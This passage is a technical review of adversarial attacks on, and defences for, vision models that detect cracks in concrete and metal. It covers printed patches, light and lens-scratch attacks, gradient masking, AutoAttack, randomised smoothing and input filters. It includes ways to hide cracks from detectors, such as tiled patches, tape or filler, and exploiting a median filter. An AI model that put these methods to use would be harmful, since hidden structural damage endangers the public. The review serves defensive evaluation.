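x is a photograph of a crack, and t is one set of simulated conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. A places the pattern δ in the photograph under those conditions, f is the detector, and c is its confidence that there is a crack. E is the average over all the photographs and conditions, and "arg min" means the pattern that minimises the expression in braces. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern, so minimising it favours smooth patterns, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a formula of this kind to attack person detectors.

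Suppose a detector reports a crack when its confidence is above 0.5, and sees one crack from four angles with a confidence of 0.9 each time. One pattern lowers the confidence to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.9 from the other three angles, so it hides the crack in only one photograph out of four. Another lowers it to 0.4 from every angle, which hides the crack in all four. An attacker who tests only the front view would pick the first pattern, while one who averages the confidence over all four angles would pick the second, because its average is 0.4 and the first pattern's is 0.69.

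Patterns that keep working under more conditions tend to be easier for people to see, according to *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographed patches. The method also depends on how realistic the simulated views are. Lian and colleagues criticise most existing work for using a few simple adjustments even though real conditions vary continuously.

### Printed patches on people, vehicles and signs

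An adversarial patch is a pattern that causes a model to make mistakes on images that contain it. The attacker limits the patch's size but not its contrast, so it is usually easy to see. RP2, an early attack on road signs, used black and white blocks, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that the attack had high success rates.

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them in 540 iPhone frames at distances of up to 9 m. They measured average precision (AP), which is like the mAP described earlier but for only one kind of object, here people. AP rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at 9 m, so the patches were most effective at close range. The patches were also more effective in dim light than in bright light.

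Lian and colleagues used a driving simulator to test 23 attacks on 48 detectors with the weather, distance and angle held constant. Attacks on vehicles reduced the detectors' average recall (the share of real objects they find) by up to 50%, but attacks on pedestrians reduced it by less than 20%, probably because many vehicle attacks cover the whole three-dimensional body, while most pedestrian attacks use flat patches. Most attacks also did poorly against the newest detectors, and their results were often weaker than the original papers reported.

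Patches can fail at long range. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against detectors built for aerial and satellite images.

### Light and lenses

An attack with light leaves nothing on the surface for an inspector to find later. Earlier experiments listed by He and colleagues used laser patterns, infrared reflections from road signs, and light pulses that change the apparent colour of a traffic light. The DoubleStar attack aims two bright lights at a pair of cameras to make the system misjudge distance. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) concludes that most such set-ups are hard to deploy. A projector can only add light, so it would have little effect on a bridge in full sun.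 It would have more effect in a tunnel or inside a tank, although a strong lamp on the inspection camera would reduce it.

Attackers can also tamper with the lens. A translucent printed sticker can make a model misclassify objects or fail to detect them, but it marks every photograph, and anyone who checks the lens will find it. He et al. tested a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover, which looks less suspicious. The scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light hits it and produces a streak across the image. On a set of driving scenes, these streaks made models that estimate distance from a single image place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Real scratches on acrylic and glass covers also caused substantial errors. The attacker needs access to the camera only once, but has to know roughly where in the image the target will appear.

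A similar error could change a repair decision. Rostami and colleagues photographed from a known distance, so a scratch wouldn't affect their conversion from pixels to millimetres. But if a system like theirs estimated the distance from the image and got it 36% too large, it would overestimate every crack width by the same proportion. Their 1.61 mm crack would measure 2.19 mm, and its severity score would rise from 39.3 to 41.9, from "Medium" to "Critical". He and colleagues tested only vehicles, so it is unknown whether a scratch could cause an error that large on a plain wall.

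The streak itself may be a bigger problem, since crack detectors respond to long thin lines. The streak is bright and most cracks are dark, but some cracks aren't, so a detector might report the streak as a crack. This attack needs sharp highlights, which polished metal produces under a lamp but matt concrete mostly doesn't.

An attacker can also target the camera itself, because it is a computer. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), a paper on factory quality inspection, gives the example of an attacker who exploits a weakness in the inspection camera to corrupt its data. That attacker controls the image file and so does not have to account for light or distance.

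### What carries over to concrete and metal

Crack inspections suit patch attacks quite well. Inspectors often photograph a wall from close up, straight on and at a fixed distance, whereas a car's camera captures a road sign from changing distances and angles. Patches work best at short range, and a flat wall avoids much of the difficulty of using flat patches on people. Because the patch has to work from fewer views, the attacker may also be able to use a less garish pattern.

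A printed square on bare concrete is conspicuous to anyone who looks. But if a drone takes thousands of photographs and people check only those that the model flags, a patch that hides a crack from the model also keeps people from checking that photograph. Some surfaces normally carry markings, such as paint on a pavement or a label on a machine part, so a patch there may not look out of place. He and colleagues mention a patch disguised as a road marking, which fooled models that estimate distance.

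Tiling protects long cracks from patches even more than from pixel changes, because an attacker has to put a separate patch in each tile. A tile in SDNET2018 covers about 64 mm of concrete, so hiding a straight crack one metre long would take a row of about 16 patches, which would attract attention.

Most attackers would find it easier to cover a crack or draw a fake one than to design an optimised patch. Studies of patches usually exclude covering the target completely, because anyone can hide a person behind a board. A hairline crack is so narrow that a smear of filler or a strip of grey tape hides it from both the model and people. A pencil line may be enough to cause a false detection. An optimised patch is useful mainly to an attacker who can't touch the crack but can put something beside it.

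There is less evidence on other inspection sensors. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), another survey, lists an attack called X-Adv, which uses physical objects to fool detectors of prohibited items in X-ray images. Inspectors also X-ray welds, so a similar attack may work there, but a foreign object next to a weld would probably show up in the image.

### Defences against patches

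Most patch defences look for the patch, cover it and pass the rest of the image to the detector. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences against 13 attacks on 11 person detectors, using 94,000 edited images. The table shows the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee. The scores on images without patches come from the paper's supplement.

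| Defence | What it looks for | AP with patches | AP without patches | Seconds per image | Against attackers who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | 92.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | areas that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce | 76.5% | 89.4% | 0.07 | weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 91.4% | 32 | largely unaffected |
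| NAPGuard | patches like those it was trained on | 75.9% | 92.7% | 0.46 | weakened |
| LGS | abrupt pixel changes | 71.6% | 86.6% | 0.83 | easily bypassed with smooth patches |
| Adyolo | "patch" as an extra kind of object | 63.1% | 92.7% | 0.06 | weakened |
| SAC | patch pixels, using a trained network | 60.9% | 92.7% | 0.04 | easily bypassed |
| Jedi | areas with unusually disordered pixels | 58.9% | 87.9% | 3.4 | relatively robust |
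| Zmask | unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7% | 91.0% | 0.42 | relatively robust |
| DIFFender | patches, using an image generator | 56.2% | 86.6% | 12 | relatively robust |

PAD, Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender held up best against adaptive attacks, but this is less impressive for three of them, which were the weakest defences to begin with. Still, Jedi and Zmask have a sound reason for holding up, because they look for properties that a patch needs in order to work. An attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

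PAD scored highly and resisted adaptive attacks, but those attacks were less direct. Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through PAD, so they made patches that blended in with their surroundings. A better attack might do more damage. PAD also takes about half a minute per image. With printed patches, it did worse than many other defences because it mistook people for patches and removed them.

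That mistake would be serious in crack detection. PAD and LGS look for abrupt changes that don't fit their surroundings, and a crack is one, so these defences could erase a real crack even when there is no attack. Filling a suspected patch with black leaves a dark shape on the concrete that the detector might report as damage, while filling it with the surrounding texture could cover a crack. An inspection team would have to measure the miss rate on clean cracked images before switching on any of these defences.

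Natural-looking patches are harder to find. Against two attacks that disguise the patch as a picture of a dog, the undefended detectors scored 71% to 73%, so these patches did less damage than ordinary ones. But SAC, Adyolo and DIFFender barely improved these scores, and DIFFender made one of them worse. On a wall, the equivalent would be a patch that looks like a stain. Training on more varied patches helps. Retraining SAC on other patches from the new collection raised its score against one previously unseen attack from 4% to 71%.

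Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, also argue that earlier defences fail on patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background. Their defence, APEX, collects every bounding box in which the detector has even slight confidence, then searches inside those boxes so that it doesn't miss a small patch in a large image. They report better results than earlier methods on all three kinds of patch. APEX relies on the assumption that a patch can push the detector's confidence below the usual threshold but not close to zero, so an adaptive attacker would try to push it lower. APEX also needs bounding boxes, which crack classifiers and segmentation models don't produce.

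The other two defences in the comparison have mathematical guarantees, but only for a limited number and size of patches. With one patch per image, they raised a YOLOv3 detector's score from 32% to about 69%, while NutNet reached 87% without a guarantee. Detectors can also be trained on attacked images, but according to *PBCAT* (2025), training against faint changes to the whole image may do little against physical attacks.

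### Why surviving random noise is not enough

Dirt, poor focus and bad light also degrade images without any attacker. In the 2026 preprint *Robustness Evaluation of a JEPA-Based Model and YOLO for Pavement Distress Classification*, Amiri, Golroo and colleagues measured how much this affects crack classification. They used 2,000 photographs of pavement, half showing single linear cracks and half showing alligator cracks, which form a network like reptile skin. The models had to tell the two apart. No photograph showed sound pavement, so the study did not measure how often the models would miss a crack.

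The two models compared were YOLOv11m-cls, a convolutional network, and StoP-JEPA, a transformer first trained on unlabelled images. StoP-JEPA divides an image into squares and uses either the average of its results for all the squares or the result for one square that combines information from the rest. The table gives accuracy on 200 test images, calculated from the recall for each kind of crack.

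| Damage to the image | YOLOv11m-cls | StoP-JEPA, average | StoP-JEPA, one square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Strongest blur | 94.5% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| Strongest sensor noise (σ = 120) | 93.4% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Impulse noise, 30% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Impulse noise, 60% | 81.3% | 71.4% | 87.6% |
| Impulse noise, 90% | 70.2% | 51.0% | 65.9% |

Sensor noise adds a random amount, typically σ steps in size, to every pixel value. Impulse noise turns random pixels black or white. Its "90%" setting changes only about 59% of the pixels, because the program can pick the same pixel more than once. That was still enough to make the averaging version of StoP-JEPA call almost every image an alligator crack, which is no better than guessing. No model was best under every kind of damage, so a good result on one kind doesn't carry over even to another kind of random damage.

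The sensor noise may also be milder than it sounds. Amiri and colleagues describe the damage in terms of their large original photographs, which they shrink to 224 × 224 pixels for the models. If they added the noise before shrinking, and shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, each final pixel would combine about 149 original ones, reducing the noise from 120 steps to about 10.

These results are useful for judging crude sabotage, such as grease on a lens. They are a poor guide to a chosen perturbation. In the linear classifier from the previous section, with n pixel values and weights of equal size w, random noise typically moves the score by σ × w × √n, because most of the changes cancel out. A chosen change of ε per value moves it by ε × w × n. The two are equal when

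ε = σ / √n = 120 / √150,528 ≈ 0.31

A linear classifier that withstands noise of 120 steps, added at the model's input resolution, may fail against a deliberately chosen change of less than one step. The ratio will differ for a neural network, which isn't linear, but Halmosi and Jelasity's attack on a street photograph also needed a change of less than a third of a step.

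## How to tell whether a defence works

One successful attack shows that a defence fails, but showing that it works is much harder because the defender has to rule out every attack within the perturbation budget, including those nobody has tried. Researchers accept as evidence either a record of surviving strong adaptive attacks or a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Very little of this evidence comes from crack images. Most of the results below come from photographs of everyday objects, and one set comes from ballot papers, where the task is similar to crack detection.

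### How a defence can hide a weakness

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradient to find altered images that fool it. A defence can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, even though such images still exist. This is called gradient masking.

The linear classifier from the section on pixel changes shows how little it takes. A change of 2/255 moved a cracked tile's score from +1.0 to −0.18 and hid the crack. Now multiply all the weights and the constant by 100. Every score keeps its sign, so at a threshold of 0.5 every image gets the same answer as before. The same pixel change moves the score from +100 to −18 and still hides the crack, but FGSM can no longer find it. For a cracked tile, the gradient of the loss is

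∇ₓL = (p − 1) · w

where w is the list of weights. At a score of 100, p differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which can't hold such a small difference next to 1, so the software rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Someone who ran only FGSM would conclude that multiplying by 100 had made the model immune.

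The same thing happens in real models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant was enough to show its weakness much more accurately.

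A model can have a masked gradient even without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Like crack classification, this is a two-way choice about dark marks on a pale surface. They ran PGD with an ε of about 8/255 on one network, using 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. At the first step, the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images, because the network's output probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that they had rounded to those values. The same could happen with a crack classifier if its training images are easy to classify, so a failed PGD attack on an undefended crack detector is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

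### How attackers get round it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes ways to recover a usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16 before the model sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker uses the real rounding step to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide many small changes to the image. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

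Other defences randomly shift, resize or blur the image, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. This method is called expectation over transformation, and patch designers also use it to handle changing views. An attacker can also avoid using the defended model's gradient by querying the model or using a substitute model.

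Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

A very small gradient should make a buyer suspicious of a defence. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) repeat an early claim that a method called defensive distillation cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to under 0.5%. They attribute the drop to gradients that were 10³⁰ times smaller. But as the linear example shows, a gradient can vanish while the same images still fool the model.

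Surviving FGSM is particularly weak evidence that a defence works, because FGSM tries only one altered version of each image. With a budget of two steps, each of the 150,528 values in a tile can take five whole-number settings, but FGSM tests only one combination. It can also overshoot. If a model fails when the pixels move by one to three steps in some direction but recovers at eight, FGSM with a budget of eight misses the failure.

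### Signs of a bad test

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. The table applies them to cracks.

| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM hides more cracks than PGD | PGD takes more steps with fresher gradients, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack hides more cracks than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has the same information and the gradient as well |
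| Raising ε doesn't raise the miss rate | The larger budget includes every change that fits the smaller one |
| Some cracks survive with no limit on the change | The attacker could swap in a picture of sound concrete |
| Random changes hide cracks that PGD can't | PGD should beat guesswork |

Attacking with no limit on how much each pixel can change is a test that takes little effort and needs no knowledge of the defence. An ε of 0.5, half the brightness range, is enough to turn every photograph into the same flat grey. If a detector still finds cracks in attacked images at that ε, either the attack is faulty or the detector reports cracks on blank pictures.

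Some researchers later took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't catch every case. They focused on defences that inject random noise into the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist of common mistakes, but warns that a completely ineffective defence could pass it.

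### AutoAttack and why it isn't enough

A tester can also accidentally weaken an attack by choosing poor settings. For example, PGD's success depends heavily on its step size. Croce and Hein therefore designed a version called APGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps have increased the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

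Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, runs APGD with two different losses, a second kind of white-box attack, and a black-box attack limited to 5,000 queries per image. The tester has no settings to choose. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10%.

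AutoAttack needs a change before it can test a crack classifier properly. One of its losses, called DLR, uses the model's raw scores so that overconfidence doesn't wipe out the gradient:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

The attack's loss needs a third class score, which a model that chooses between "cracked" and "uncracked" doesn't have. Mahmood and colleagues had the same problem when classifying ballots. They adapted the loss to two classes, which also solved their problem of zero gradients. A team that instead left out the attack because it doesn't run on two classes would lose the one best suited to an overconfident model.

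Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is the same for every defence, so it can miss a weakness that an attacker who has studied the defence would find. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a recent example. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network, using a rule called CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an ε of 8/255.

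| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The most effective refinement to plain PGD was to find the component that masked the gradient, CrossMax, and replace it while building the attack. Zhang and colleagues then tested the resulting images on the defence with CrossMax restored.

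A simpler check would have revealed the problem earlier. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have a slightly altered version that changes the model's answer, and then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the one from the defence's original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

Attack results can be wrong too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated the damage because each stage of their attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some changes were far larger than 8/255. One of the defence's designers found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and test them with a separate program, which any crack-detection team could also do.

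A defence may not be safe even if its designers have tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke every one of the 13 published defences they examined, though nearly all had come with adaptive tests. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each has to fit the defence it targets. They argue that the original tests didn't support the results, but they don't claim that the ideas behind the 13 defences are worthless.

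### A sound test for a crack detector

Few crack studies run any attacks, so a team that buys or builds a defended detector will probably have to organise its own test. The test should include PGD with many steps and a loss based on raw scores, a query attack, a transfer attack, and at least one attack designed around the defence by someone who wants to break it. The budget should rise from zero through values such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and keep rising until the detector fails.

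The attacker needs only one method to work on each crack, so an evaluation has to count a crack as hidden if any of the attacks hides it. Suppose PGD hides 40 cracks out of 100 and a query attack hides 30, including 15 that PGD also hides. Together they hide 55. Averaging the two results would give 35, which makes the detector look much safer than it is.

Counting per crack also avoids the problems of counting by tile or pixel. The team must first define what counts as finding a crack, for instance an alarm on enough of its length to send an inspector there. It should also report results by crack width, as probability-of-detection tests do for other inspection methods, because an average may hide that the model misses every hairline crack.

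The sample also has to be large enough. If an attack hides none of 100 cracks, the true miss rate could still be 3%, because a detector with that miss rate would detect all 100 about 5% of the time. How much a few per cent matters depends on the use. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that an attack that works on only 10% of ballots could swing a close race by 2.5 percentage points, while an attacker targeting a bridge may care about a single crack.

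The miss rate under attack means little without the miss rate and false-alarm rate on untouched images. The false-alarm rate matters because a detector that labels everything as cracked never misses a crack. A defence can also stop many attacks and still cause more misses overall. Suppose it cuts the miss rate under attack from 90% to 30%, but raises the ordinary miss rate from 4% to 15%. If someone attacks 1% of the cracks, the total miss rate rises from 4.9% to 15.2%. The defence lowers the total miss rate only if attackers target more than about 15% of all cracks. An owner might still want it if attackers are likely to pick the most dangerous cracks, but needs all these figures to decide.

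### A guarantee from random noise

A mathematical guarantee avoids the question of whether the testers tried hard enough. For large image models, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of typical size σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that, with two classes, this answer can't change if the L2 size of the attack is less than

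R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Φ⁻¹(p) converts it into a number of standard deviations: a normally distributed quantity lies below that point with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes for "cracked",

R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

The proof works because changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and lies at right angles to δ, and the winning share falls to

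Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. For a change of 0.2, the share falls from 90% to 68.5%, so "cracked" still wins. At 0.32 it reaches 50%, and the majority could flip. No classifier can do worse than this, however it works inside. The proof doesn't use the gradient, so masking can't distort the result.

Researchers call this radius a certificate. Unfortunately, 0.32 is very small. Changing every one of a tile's 150,528 values by 2/255 gives an L2 size of

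2/255 × √150,528 ≈ 3.04

This is more than nine times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it, though the attack might still fail. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the tile, the certificate covers only about 0.2 of a brightness step per value, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. If the attacker changes only the 600 pixels of a crack, the certificate covers 1.9 steps per value.

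Adding more votes doesn't increase the radius enough to cover the 2/255 attack, because the software can only estimate p from a sample, and even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. If 100,000 copies all vote the same way, and the allowed chance of error is 0.1%, the radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. To cover the attack, σ would have to be about 0.8, which is noise of roughly 200 brightness steps on a scale of 255.

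As the previous section warned, surviving random noise is little evidence that a model will withstand changes chosen by an attacker. Smoothing does convert robustness to noise into a guarantee against chosen changes, but only against much smaller ones. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 size of 97 over a whole tile, about 300 times the certified radius in this example.

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results for the noise level that worked best at each radius.

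| L2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

At a radius of 3.0, close to the size of the 2/255 attack, the guarantee held for only one image in eight. Certifying each image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on one graphics card, so certifying all 56,092 tiles of SDNET2018 would take about 71 days. A majority vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, but the method declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Sending those images to a person is sensible, but an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by causing close votes on many more images.

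### What the noise does to a faint crack

Smoothing works only if the classifier recognises the crack in most of the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues train their classifier on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the noise is about 64 brightness steps, while a faint crack may be only 16 steps darker than the concrete around it.

A long crack can still be detectable despite this noise. A 600-pixel crack has 1,800 colour values, and averaging them reduces the noise to 64 / √1,800, or about 1.5 steps. The 16-step difference then stands out clearly, provided the model averages along the right line. A hairline crack one pixel wide and 20 long has only 60 values, which leaves about 8 steps of noise in the average, so the 16-step difference is only twice the noise. A tile has thousands of places where such a line could lie, and chance alone will make many of them look just as dark.

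There seems to be no published test of randomised smoothing on crack images. The closest measurement is in *Automated crack propagation measurement on asphalt concrete specimens*, where Zhu and Al-Qadi (2023) added noise to images of asphalt samples breaking in a laboratory. Their model compares two frames and marks the crack's edges. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of true edge pixels that the model finds.

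| Noise (brightness steps) | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.664 |
| 15 | 0.592 |
| 25 | 0.529 |

The model lost 30% of its score with well under half the noise that smoothing with σ = 0.25 would add. But this probably makes smoothing look worse than it would be, because Zhu and Al-Qadi hadn't trained the model on noisy images and their scoring gave no credit for an edge that was one pixel out. Marking exact edges is also harder than detecting whether a tile contains a crack.

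Other crack studies help even less. *Fine-tuning vision foundation model for crack segmentation in civil infrastructures* (2023) reports tests with "artificial noise", but these tests darkened and blurred the images, which is a different kind of damage. Amiri and colleagues ran noise tests but didn't measure missed cracks.

Taking the photograph from closer up would help the crack detector, but it would leave this attack just as far outside the certificate. Cohen and colleagues point out that images with more pixels can tolerate more noise. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction roughly doubles the tolerable σ, and therefore the radius, but it also doubles the L2 size of a 2/255 change.

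If the noise hides a crack, the classifier may learn to label such images "uncracked". It could then give that label to 90 per cent of the noisy copies, and the software would issue a certificate with a radius of 0.32 for a missed crack.

### Does a certificate make an inspection secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and certificates for wrong answers are central to their case. A certificate's radius is the distance from the input image within which the model's answer stays the same. It doesn't show that the answer is right or that nobody has altered the image. An attacker who pushes a cracked tile far enough past the decision boundary gets a certificate for "uncracked".

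A program that labels every tile "uncracked" is right on 85.1% of the bridge-deck tiles in SDNET2018. No attack can change its answers, so its certified accuracy is 85.1% at every radius, even though it misses every crack. A useful report would give the share of real cracks that the detector both finds and certifies.

Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate covers only one kind of change. An L2 radius gives little protection against a small change to every pixel, and usually none against rotating the image. Certificates against evasion don't cover poisoning either, although *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapts the method to altered training labels. Publishing the radii can help an attacker by showing where to search, so Cullen and colleagues would share them only with trusted users. More broadly, they worry that owners who hear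 the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is still better than none, and answer that overconfidence may cancel the benefit. A better reply follows from the definition of the radius, which is the distance within which the detector's answer stays constant. Suppose an image arrives with a radius of 0.32, and the attacker can't have changed it by more than 0.3. The original image then lies inside the radius, so it would have received the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack didn't cause the error. They accept that the answer stays constant when the attacker's budget is known to be within the radius.

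Certificates are also useful in testing because they cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, which AutoAttack can't do. If a detector finds 80 of 100 test cracks, each with a certified radius of at least 0.32, no attack smaller than 0.32 can hide more than the other 20.

For crack inspection, the weak point is the assumed limit on how much an attacker changes the image. Someone who can edit the image file has no reason to keep the change within an L2 size of 0.32. Shifting every value in a tile by one brightness step, which no inspector would notice, produces a change with an L2 size of 1.52.

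## Cleaning the image before the model sees it

An input filter slightly alters every photograph before it reaches the crack detector, to destroy an attacker's pixel changes while leaving the crack intact. The owner can add one without retraining the detector or knowing how it works, which makes filters attractive for inspection software bought from a supplier. But most filters remove fine detail, which can include early cracks.

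### Four simple filters and what they do to a thin line

Feature squeezing removes detail that a model shouldn't need, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels. An ordinary image file has 256 levels (8 bits). Reducing it to 3 bits leaves eight, about 36 steps apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. A concrete pixel at 100 becomes 109, even if an attacker has changed it to 93 or 107. Near the midpoint between two levels, however, the filter can enlarge an attacker's change from one step to about 36.

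Whether a faint crack stays visible depends on the brightness of the concrete. If the concrete is at 125 and the crack at 109, both become 109 and the crack disappears. If the concrete is at 135 and the crack at 119, they become 146 and 109, which more than doubles the difference between them. Across all brightnesses, a crack 16 steps darker than its surroundings disappears about 56% of the time.

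JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of wave patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest patterns. Pixel changes that alternate between lighter and darker consist largely of fine patterns, and many of those patterns round to zero. A thin line loses some of its patterns too. With the usual rounding table at quality 50, a vertical line one pixel wide and 16 steps darker than plain concrete comes out about 10 steps darker if it lies near the middle of a block, and smears into the neighbouring pixels. A line only 3 steps darker disappears. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) cites earlier work that found JPEG alone far from effective, and criticises filters of this kind for losing significant information.

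The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a window around it. A 5 × 5 window holds 25 pixels, so the middle value is the 13th when they are sorted by brightness. When the window is centred on a straight dark line 2 pixels wide, it holds 10 dark pixels and 15 light ones, so the middle value is light and the line vanishes. If the line is 3 pixels wide, 15 of the 25 pixels are dark and the line keeps its full width. A straight line remains only if it is wider than half the window's width.

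| Window | Widest line that vanishes | Crack width in SDNET2018 photographs | Crack width in *Inspect Any Crack* photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 pixel | 0.25 mm | 0.07 mm |
| 5 × 5 | 2 pixels | 0.50 mm | 0.14 mm |
| 7 × 7 | 3 pixels | 0.75 mm | 0.22 mm |

Real cracks bend and have blurred edges, so the cut-off is less sharp in practice. But a 5 × 5 filter would still remove many cracks that the detector now finds in SDNET2018, even when the images have not been attacked.

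*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that median smoothing works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, while reducing the colour depth works better against small changes to every pixel. The way a median is calculated explains the result for median smoothing. On plain concrete, an attacker can change up to 12 of the 25 pixels in a window by any amount without changing the median. If the attacker instead moves every pixel up or down by two steps, the median also moves by two steps.

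An attacker who knows about the median filter can use it to help hide a crack from the detector. If the crack is 3 pixels wide and the filter is 5 × 5, the attacker only has to paint over a one-pixel-wide strip along one edge of the crack, and the filter removes the remaining two pixels of its width.

Total-variation minimisation looks for an image z that stays close to the input x but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

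minimise Σ(zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ · TV(z)

TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the patch-design formula, and λ sets the strength of the filter. A common version first discards a random share of the pixels and fills the gaps using the same rule. On plain concrete, the filter lightens a long straight line w pixels wide by λ/w steps. With λ = 16, a one-pixel line that was 16 steps darker than the concrete vanishes, while a four-pixel line keeps 12 of its 16 steps. The filter lightens a single dark pixel by up to 2λ, or 32 steps, because the pixel differs from four neighbours, while a pixel in a one-pixel line differs from only two. It therefore removes specks more readily than lines, as an inspector would want, but it also removes hairlines before wider lines.

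Training the detector on filtered images may help it recognise cracks that the filter has blurred or lightened, but it can't recover cracks that the filter has deleted.

### Four filters tested on factory products

*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* reports the most direct test of these filters in industrial inspection, from the EU research project STAR. The classifier checked images of the upper part of Philips baby soothers (pacifiers) for defects, which could harm a child if missed. The researchers attacked it with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool, then tested each defence against each attack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, and NewtonFool gradually lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer.

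Before the attacks, the classifier's accuracy was between 93% and 98%, depending on the experiment.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Result with the four filters |
|---|---|---|
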